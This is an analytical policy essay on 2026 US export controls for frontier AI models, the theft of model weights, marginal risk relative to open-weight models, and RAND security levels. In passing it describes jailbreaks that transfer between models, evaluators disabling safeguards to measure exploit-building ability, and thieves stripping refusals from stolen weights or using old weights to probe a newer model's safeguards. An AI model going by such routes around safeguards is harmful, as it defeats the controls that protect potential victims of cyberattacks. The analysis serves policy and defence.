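When someone in Canada types a question into Fable 5, the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and only text crosses the border. In his letter, Lutnick treated such use as an export of the model. Under the January 2025 rule, only moving the weights had counted as an export, and BIS had praised API access as a safe way to share the benefits of AI.

Mayer Brown gives several reasons to doubt that Commerce had the authority:

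- In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the position that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026.
- Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would let BIS regulate remote access. If BIS already had this power, the bill would be largely unnecessary.
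- Export law defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter did not identify any such item.
- One of the two legal grounds in the letter concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement covered foreigners from every country.

The last point is weaker than it seems, because a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in a friendly country. The other ground was a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which seems broad enough to cover a model that writes exploits. Mayer Brown also accepts that public evidence supports the concern about foreign military intelligence.

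Commerce might have had a better argument if it had focused on the models' output. Export rules already control technology for developing "intrusion software", with exceptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. If a model gives a foreign user detailed instructions for building such software, those instructions might need a licence even if access to the model does not. But this would justify controls on only some of a model's answers, and Commerce restricted all of them, including help with spreadsheets.

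Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's legal authority. Commerce ended the licence requirement soon afterwards, which may have left the court with little to decide, so the government could try the same approach again without knowing whether it is lawful.

### Controlling access is different from preventing theft

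A developer can cut off someone who uses a hosted model, but not someone who has stolen the weights. A government can strictly regulate access to hosted models without doing anything to prevent the theft of weights.

| Measure | What companies had to do | Effect on weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, 2023 | Tell the government who held the weights and how they were protected | Indirect at best |
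| Export rule, January 2025 | Get a licence to send weights abroad, and secure them there | Stronger protection abroad, had BIS enforced it |
| Directive, June 2026 | Get a licence before foreigners could use two models | Very little |

While Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were switched off, their weights still existed, and Anthropic had no new duty to guard them. The ban on access for foreign employees might have slightly reduced the risk of insider theft, but American employees can steal weights too. Licence requirements also don't deter people who intend to steal weights.

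In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the ban on foreign staff also shut most engineers at American AI companies out of their own companies' best models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born. This is probably an exaggeration, since many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign persons. But losing even a fifth of its engineers could hurt a company's security work as much as its research.

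### Is it incoherent to control closed weights and exempt open ones?

Under the January 2025 rule, a company would have needed a licence to give its most advanced weights to a hospital in Brazil, and BIS would normally have refused. The rule exempted published weights, so the same company could have posted them online without a licence, making them available to everyone, including the Chinese military. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that exemptions like this made the rule largely symbolic.

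BIS's own reasoning makes the charge harder to answer. It wanted strict control of closed weights because a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to them. Publishing weights is a deliberate choice that gives every terrorist group the same access.

The best reply is that restricting open weights would have achieved less and done more harm than restricting closed ones. The best open models of January 2025 were weaker than the best closed ones, and anyone could already download them, so controlling them would have prevented little. It would also have hindered work that depends on having the weights, such as independent research into defences against cyberattacks. Controlling closed weights protected something attackers did not yet have, and most foreign customers could still use the models through an API. Companies were also unlikely to exploit the loophole by publishing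 a closed model's weights, because that would mean giving away a very expensive product. Once an open model caught up with a closed one, the rule no longer controlled the closed one.

In this respect the June 2026 directive is harder to defend, because it removed the API access that had made the earlier rule tolerable. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such controls lead foreign customers to avoid American AI and turn to open models, many of them Chinese. They note that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 almost immediately after the directive and advertised it as free of borders.

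Z.ai could not have trained a model in response to the directive within days, so the directive can only have affected when the model was released and how it was advertised. But Graylin and Rosenwasser are probably right that some customers will remember how suddenly they lost access.

But customers and attackers need different things. A foreign company that uses AI to write routine software might find GLM-5.2 good enough and never switch back. An intelligence service looking for unknown flaws in Chrome would have found GLM-5.2 a poor substitute, because it scored far below even Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview at building exploits. So in June 2026 the directive did withhold something that attackers could not download, though it also greatly burdened everyone else.

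That advantage was short-lived. *The Mythos Gate vs the DeepSeek Door*, a newsletter article, argues that limits on access to Anthropic's Mythos models work only while those models stay meaningfully ahead of the best open-weight alternative. By August, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, but not at carrying out long attacks.

The reply also fails if an open model becomes better at hacking than every closed one. Under the January 2025 rule, its developer would have needed no licence to publish it, and its release could have freed less powerful closed models from control as well. Exempting open weights makes sense only if officials are ready to stop such a release beforehand, which would require a cyber risk threshold that no agency has published.

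## What does marginal-risk reasoning imply for protecting closed weights from theft?

By NTIA's reasoning, stealing a closed model's weights adds danger only if it lets the thief do something that attackers could not already do. How much danger it adds depends on how far ahead the model is of the best open-weight model, how much its safeguards and monitoring had limited what attackers could do with it, and how soon open-weight models will catch up.

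In 2026 that lead was usually between four and eight months. A short lead limits what a thief gains from any one theft, but this is a weaker argument against expensive security than it seems.

### What NTIA wrote about theft

NTIA's report mentions the theft or leak of model weights only in three endnotes. One cites the news story about the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. Another suggests that attackers might use an open-weight model to help steal a closed one. The third quotes Microsoft's comment, which warned that precautions will sometimes fail and that the results could include "the intentional exfiltration of an advanced AI model by a nation state actor". Exfiltration means secretly copying data out of a system.

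NTIA wrote that closed models "carry their own unique benefits and risks" and attached Microsoft's warning to that sentence, but it didn't say what the unique risks were. Theft is an obvious candidate, since people can download open weights without stealing them.

NTIA therefore never applied its three marginal-risk conditions to a stolen model. Applying them to one extends its reasoning, and NTIA might not have agreed with the results. But the conditions fit theft fairly well, because a thief can do the same things with the weights as someone who downloads them legally.

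### Comparing a thief with other attackers

Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals, and the developer can't watch what they do or close their account, as it could with a user of its own service. How much risk this adds depends on who could already use the service and how strong its safeguards are. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so most criminals had no legitimate way to use it, and stealing it would have given them all of its abilities at once. Theft adds much less risk if the developer sells the model to everyone and its safeguards are weak.

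An attacker using the best open-weight model is already free of safeguards and monitoring, so the only added advantage of stealing closed weights is a more capable model. If the open-weight model is just as capable, the theft adds nothing. RAND (2024) applies the same logic in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI companies could protect their models. It says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

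NTIA would also compare the stolen model with ordinary tools and small AI models, but these are rarely the strongest alternative to a leading closed model.

In a hypothetical example, a closed model without restrictions could find 80 of 100 software flaws. The baseline for measuring the marginal risk of its theft is what the attacker could do with the best alternative.

| Situation | Flaws found through the developer's service | Flaws found with the best open-weight model | Flaws that theft adds |
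|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of the theft | 40 | 55 | 25 |
| The same day, if attackers can reliably jailbreak the service | 75 | 55 | 5 |
| Three months later, with the safeguards working | 40 | 70 | 10 |
| Once open-weight models catch up | 40 | 80 | 0 |

The figure of 5 for the jailbroken service is a poor reason to think that theft would do little harm, because the developer might fix the jailbreak within a week. Its customers would then be back to finding 40 flaws, while the thief could still find 80.

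### How long the advantage lasts

Suppose open-weight models take six months to match a closed model's new ability, and someone steals the closed model's weights one month after it gains that ability. The thief then has at most five months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. In general, a theft t months into a lag of L months gives an advantage that lasts at most L − t months. In practice the thief will benefit less than this, because getting the model running takes time and the lead shrinks as open-weight models improve.

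The lag was probably longer when NTIA wrote its report. Unlearn.AI, a company that submitted a comment, estimated it at six months to a year, and the Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half. By those estimates, the same theft would have given an advantage of 5 to 17 months.

The answer also depends on what the thief wants to do. In 2026, open-weight models took about four months to approach Mythos Preview at building exploits, but about eight months to start completing the long simulated attacks that closed models had first completed in December 2025. A thief who stole closed weights a month into each gap would have had about three months' advantage in building exploits and about seven in running a whole operation.

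The advantage could last longer than the formula suggests for two reasons. First, published estimates of the lag count from the day a closed model is released, but the developer has the finished weights before then. If someone steals them two months before release and open-weight models catch up six months after it, the advantage lasts eight months.

The thief might also keep access to the developer's systems and take the next model. If the developer finishes a better model every few months, such a thief would never have to wait for open-weight models to catch up. In the example, a single theft therefore gives the thief an advantage for at most five months, but a lasting breach could extend it much longer.

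### What an attacker could do in that time

In the joint test of July 2026, the most capable closed models ran arbitrary code on the target for an average of 20 of the 41 Chrome flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so those models were in roughly the same state as stolen copies would be.

As a rough illustration, if ten similar flaws became known every month, an attacker with one of those closed models could expect about 24 complete exploits over five months, and an attacker with Kimi K3 might get none. In the test, each model also received the patch for the flaw, so the result mainly applies to people who are slow to install updates. But many organisations are slow, and a single working browser exploit can be enough to break into one.

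A thief's actual advantage in 2026 would have been shorter than five months. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and its weights were due out at the end of August. Someone who stole Mythos Preview in May, a month after Anthropic announced it, would have had a clear lead for a little over three months.

A thief could still have done serious damage in three months. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A thief with the same model could have searched the same software at the same time and exploited some of the flaws before the software's owners fixed them.

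### One secret owner or everyone

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them, including the people who defend hospitals and banks. A thief has good reason to tell nobody. That secrecy makes theft much less dangerous than publication in one way, because one intelligence service will attack fewer targets than thousands of criminals would.

But defenders gain nothing from a theft, and they may not know it has happened. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, security teams learned what attackers would soon be able to use and could patch faster. After an undetected theft, they would keep assuming that the best model available to attackers was an open-weight one. Some defenders could still use the hosted version of the stolen model, which has the same underlying capabilities, although its filters might block part of their work.

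NTIA's three conditions cover what a model adds to what was already available, but not how many attackers have the model or whether defenders know they have it.

The marginal risk also depends on who steals the weights. If a company guards its weights well, only capable states are likely to succeed in stealing them, and these states already employ people who can find flaws and write exploits. A state would therefore gain less new ability from a stolen model than an amateur would. It would mostly gain speed and volume, which are still a considerable advantage when the aim is to use a flaw before it is patched.

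Stolen weights can also become public. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing news reports about LLaMA and a model from Mistral. A state would probably keep a stolen model to itself, since the model's value depends on others not having it. A criminal might sell copies, and any buyer could put the weights online.

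### What it costs to run a stolen model

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, and needs computing power to run the model, according to RAND. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, so computing power is the more serious obstacle.

Running a model costs much less than training one. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, and says running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens for each run of its simulated network attack, which would cost less than $500 at that price. A thief could pay for more than 156,000 such runs before spending as much as the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

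This calculation combines a 2024 price for an older model with a test from 2026, so the exact number means little. But it suggests that cost would not deter anyone who only wanted to carry out a few hundred attacks. The saving is smaller for a thief who plans to use the model more. NTIA notes in an endnote that the computing power people save by starting with a trained model depends on how much they then use it.

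Even a well-funded thief needs suitable hardware to run a stolen model. RAND says the weights of leading models take up terabytes of storage, so a laptop could not run them. A state could probably find enough advanced chips to run some copies, but a criminal group might struggle to rent them without attracting attention. Export controls on chips can therefore reduce the harm after a theft by limiting how many copies of the stolen model a rival state can run at once.

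### What NTIA feared from countries of concern

NTIA came closest to discussing the consequences of theft in its chapter on geopolitics, although it was writing about published weights. It worried that "countries of concern", a government term for rival states, would benefit from American open-weight models. Their companies could use these models instead of training their own and spend the savings on marketing and new or better products. Their engineers could also learn from the models. The think tank CNAS had told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed about as well.

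The countries' armed forces and spies could benefit too. NTIA lists possible uses such as recognising targets, simulating combat and controlling swarms of drones. Anyone with the weights can run a model locally, so these countries could use it where network connections are poor, and the American developer would not know how they were using it.

NTIA also thought open weights could help these countries avoid the effects of American chip controls. The US government restricts exports of advanced chips partly to slow the development of powerful models with military uses. A country that can download a finished model doesn't have to invest as much in chips to get similar performance. But NTIA didn't treat this as proof that restrictions on weights were needed. It said the marginal risk was unknown, and it was uncertain how much each country would rely on American models instead of its own research.

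Most of this reasoning applies more strongly to stolen closed weights, since the best closed models are better than the best open ones and a country that steals a model doesn't have to share it with anyone. Whether the weights are open or stolen, they let a country skip the training, but it still needs chips to use the model on a large scale.

The passage now applies more to theft than to publication. In 2024, many of the best open-weight models were American. By late 2026, the open-weight model that was best at hacking came from Beijing, so a Chinese intelligence agency had little to gain from a weaker American one. It could still gain a great deal from stealing American companies' closed models. If NTIA's concern was sound, it is now mainly a reason to guard closed weights.

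### Why the runway depends on weight security

NTIA's plan relied on closed models for early warning, which gives policymakers time to prepare only while those models' weights stay private. If a thief puts the weights online, that time ends the same day, whatever lag the government has measured between closed and open models.

Officials counting on a six-month runway should therefore ask how likely the weights are to stay secret for that long. Suppose a company's weights have a 5% chance of leaking to the public each month. The chance that they stay secret for six months is 0.95^6, or about 74%. But if four companies have equally capable models, a leak from any one of them ends the runway. If the leaks are independent, the chance that all four sets of weights stay secret for six months is 0.95^24, or about 29%.

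The 5% is invented, and the true figure could be much lower. But the calculation shows why each leading company's security matters to everyone, since three careful companies can't preserve the runway if a fourth lets its weights be stolen.

If a state secretly stole a closed model's weights, officials would have less time to prepare and might not notice. They would still have time to prepare for criminals, who would have to wait for an open-weight model, but the state would already have the ability. NTIA listed ten factors for deciding which models to monitor. How well a company protects its weights was not among them, and it would be a sensible addition.

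Poor security can also make publishing a model look safer. NTIA compares the risk of publishing weights with the risk of keeping them closed, which is higher if the weights are likely to leak. In another invented example, attackers would find 60 flaws if a company published its model and 40 if they could only use the guarded service, so publishing would help them find 20 more. If there is a 50% chance that the weights will leak, attackers can expect to find 50 flaws even if the company does not publish, so publishing would help them find only 10 more. If a leak is certain, publishing makes no difference to the number they find.

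A company with poor security could therefore use that weakness as an argument for open release. NTIA partly answered this argument by saying that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. Officials could avoid the problem by comparing open release with a closed model that the company guards properly, and treating the poor security as a separate fault for the company to fix.

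### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can get some of the value of a closed model through distillation, without having its weights. Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable.

Distillation shortens the lag, which reduces how long a stolen model is worth having. A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its lead by letting rivals collect millions of its model's answers.

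For hacking, however, distillation seems a poor substitute for theft, because a rival can't train on answers the service refuses to give. The Decoder points out that UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' full hacking ability only by switching off safeguards, so almost none of that ability is available through the public service.

Someone who stole a closed model's weights could collect the answers that filters normally block and use them to train an open-weight model. This would shorten the lag between closed and open models for everyone, even if the thief never published the stolen weights, and outsiders might mistake the result for ordinary progress.

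Rivals can also catch up through their own research. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits soon after Kimi K3 had failed to do so, and Z.ai may have achieved this without copying anyone.

Rivals may also learn a company's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are harder to protect than weights because they are not all in one file, and people can pass some of them on in a short conversation. RAND identifies 44 ways attackers might obtain such knowledge, proposes five levels of protection, and warns that disclosure could erode a technological lead. The lag could therefore shrink even if nobody steals another set of weights.

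### RAND's security levels

The idea of graded levels comes from RAND's earlier study of model weights, for which RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The researchers sorted attackers into five categories by their resources and estimated which categories could carry out each kind of attack. They then defined five security levels.

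*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, reports 38 distinct kinds of attack. The attackers range from opportunistic criminals to states with very large resources.

Security Level 5 is the highest level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a May 2026 paper that turns the level into detailed requirements, describes it as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber institutions. These institutions may be years ahead of publicly known techniques. Companies also can't simply lock the weights away, because they have to keep their models online for customers.

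RAND warned in a 2024 study, following an interim version in 2023, that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the study, had already said in an interview for VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models might well become significant for national security within two years. That forecast was reasonably good, as the Commerce Department cited national security when it tried to control closed weights in January 2025. Mythos Preview made the concern much more concrete in 2026.

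Each of RAND's security levels describes which attackers a company could probably stop. RAND expected the level a particular model needs to depend on an assessment of that model's risks. That assessment could include a comparison with the best open-weight model.

Two policies already link the protection of closed weights to what other developers have released. The January 2025 export rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as Williams and colleagues described it in October 2025, allows the company to protect its weights less strictly if comparable public models have weaker security.

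The export rule had the better principle, even if its measure of ability was flawed. When an equally capable open-weight model exists, attackers already have what they would get from a theft. A rival's poorly guarded closed model is available to them only if someone steals it. A company that lowers its own security because a rival's is weak gives thieves a second target and may encourage a third company to do the same.

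Companies' own commitments matter because neither the government's 2023 reporting duty nor its export rule set a minimum level of protection for weights stored in the United States. RAND noted that several companies had published policies matching safety requirements to a model's risks. It argued that such policies work only if outsiders, as well as the company, can judge how much security the company's measures provide. Officials can't tell from a promise of "strong" protection whether the weights are safe from a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service, or neither.

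### Does a short lag make protection poor value?

A short lag can lead to two opposite conclusions. One is that the highest levels of security are a waste of money. If an equally good open-weight model will be free in four months, a company that spends heavily to stop a state from stealing its weights delays the state's access to that capability by four months at most. The company might do more good by spending the money on patching software.

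The other response is to treat the lag as time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get the same abilities without the same safeguards. AISI also repeats official British advice to improve basic security and use AI in defence. If defenders have only four months for this work, a theft that shortens the lag by one month is a serious loss.

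An invented example can test both arguments. Suppose defenders fix the most dangerous flaws first, and over the six months after a new closed model arrives, their monthly fixes remove 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the original danger.

| Lag | Danger removed before open-weight models catch up | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 100% | 17% |
| Three months | 80% | 27% |

If a thief puts the weights online on the first day, defenders lose all of that head start. Preventing the theft is therefore worth 100 with a six-month lag and 80 with a three-month lag. Halving the lag makes protection less valuable, consistent with the first argument, but only by a fifth. The second argument is also right that each month is worth more on average when the lag is shorter. But that alone doesn't justify spending more in total, because the total benefit has still fallen.

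The benefit of protecting closed weights depends on how quickly defenders can start fixing vulnerabilities. If they need three months to organise first, a three-month lag gives them no useful time, so protecting it doesn't help them. Faster patching and better weight security therefore make each other more useful.

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily make a stolen model less useful, either, because the model's lead may be larger while it lasts. In the earlier hypothetical example, closed models led by 320 points on CAISI's scale when the lag was eight months, and by 500 points when it was five. If someone steals a model on its first day and open-weight models catch up at a steady rate, the thief's average lead is 160 points over eight months or 250 points over five. Multiplying the average lead by the lag gives 1,280 and 1,250 point-months, which are almost the same.

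A company can also use the same guards, machines and vetted staff to protect each new model. This weakens the argument that protection is a waste of money, which treats each model separately. Each set of weights loses most of its value within months, but the company always has something worth stealing as long as it keeps training models that are better than the open-weight ones. For cyber risk, the argument becomes convincing only if the lag between closed and open-weight models falls almost to zero.

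A short lag makes protecting weights easier in one respect, because the company has to keep each model's weights secret for months instead of years. If the chance of a leak is 5% each month, weights have a 74% chance of staying secret for six months but only a 29% chance of staying secret for two years. A company could reserve its strictest protection for its newest models and relax protection for older ones as open-weight models catch up.

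The company should still be careful about how far it relaxes its protections. NTIA cites a jailbreak discovered on Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude. A jailbreak that carries over between different companies' models could probably also carry over from a company's old model to its new one, so a thief might use the old model's weights to look for ways past the new model's safeguards. The company would also have to compare each dangerous ability separately, because a closed model that no longer leads at hacking may still be ahead of every open-weight model in biology.
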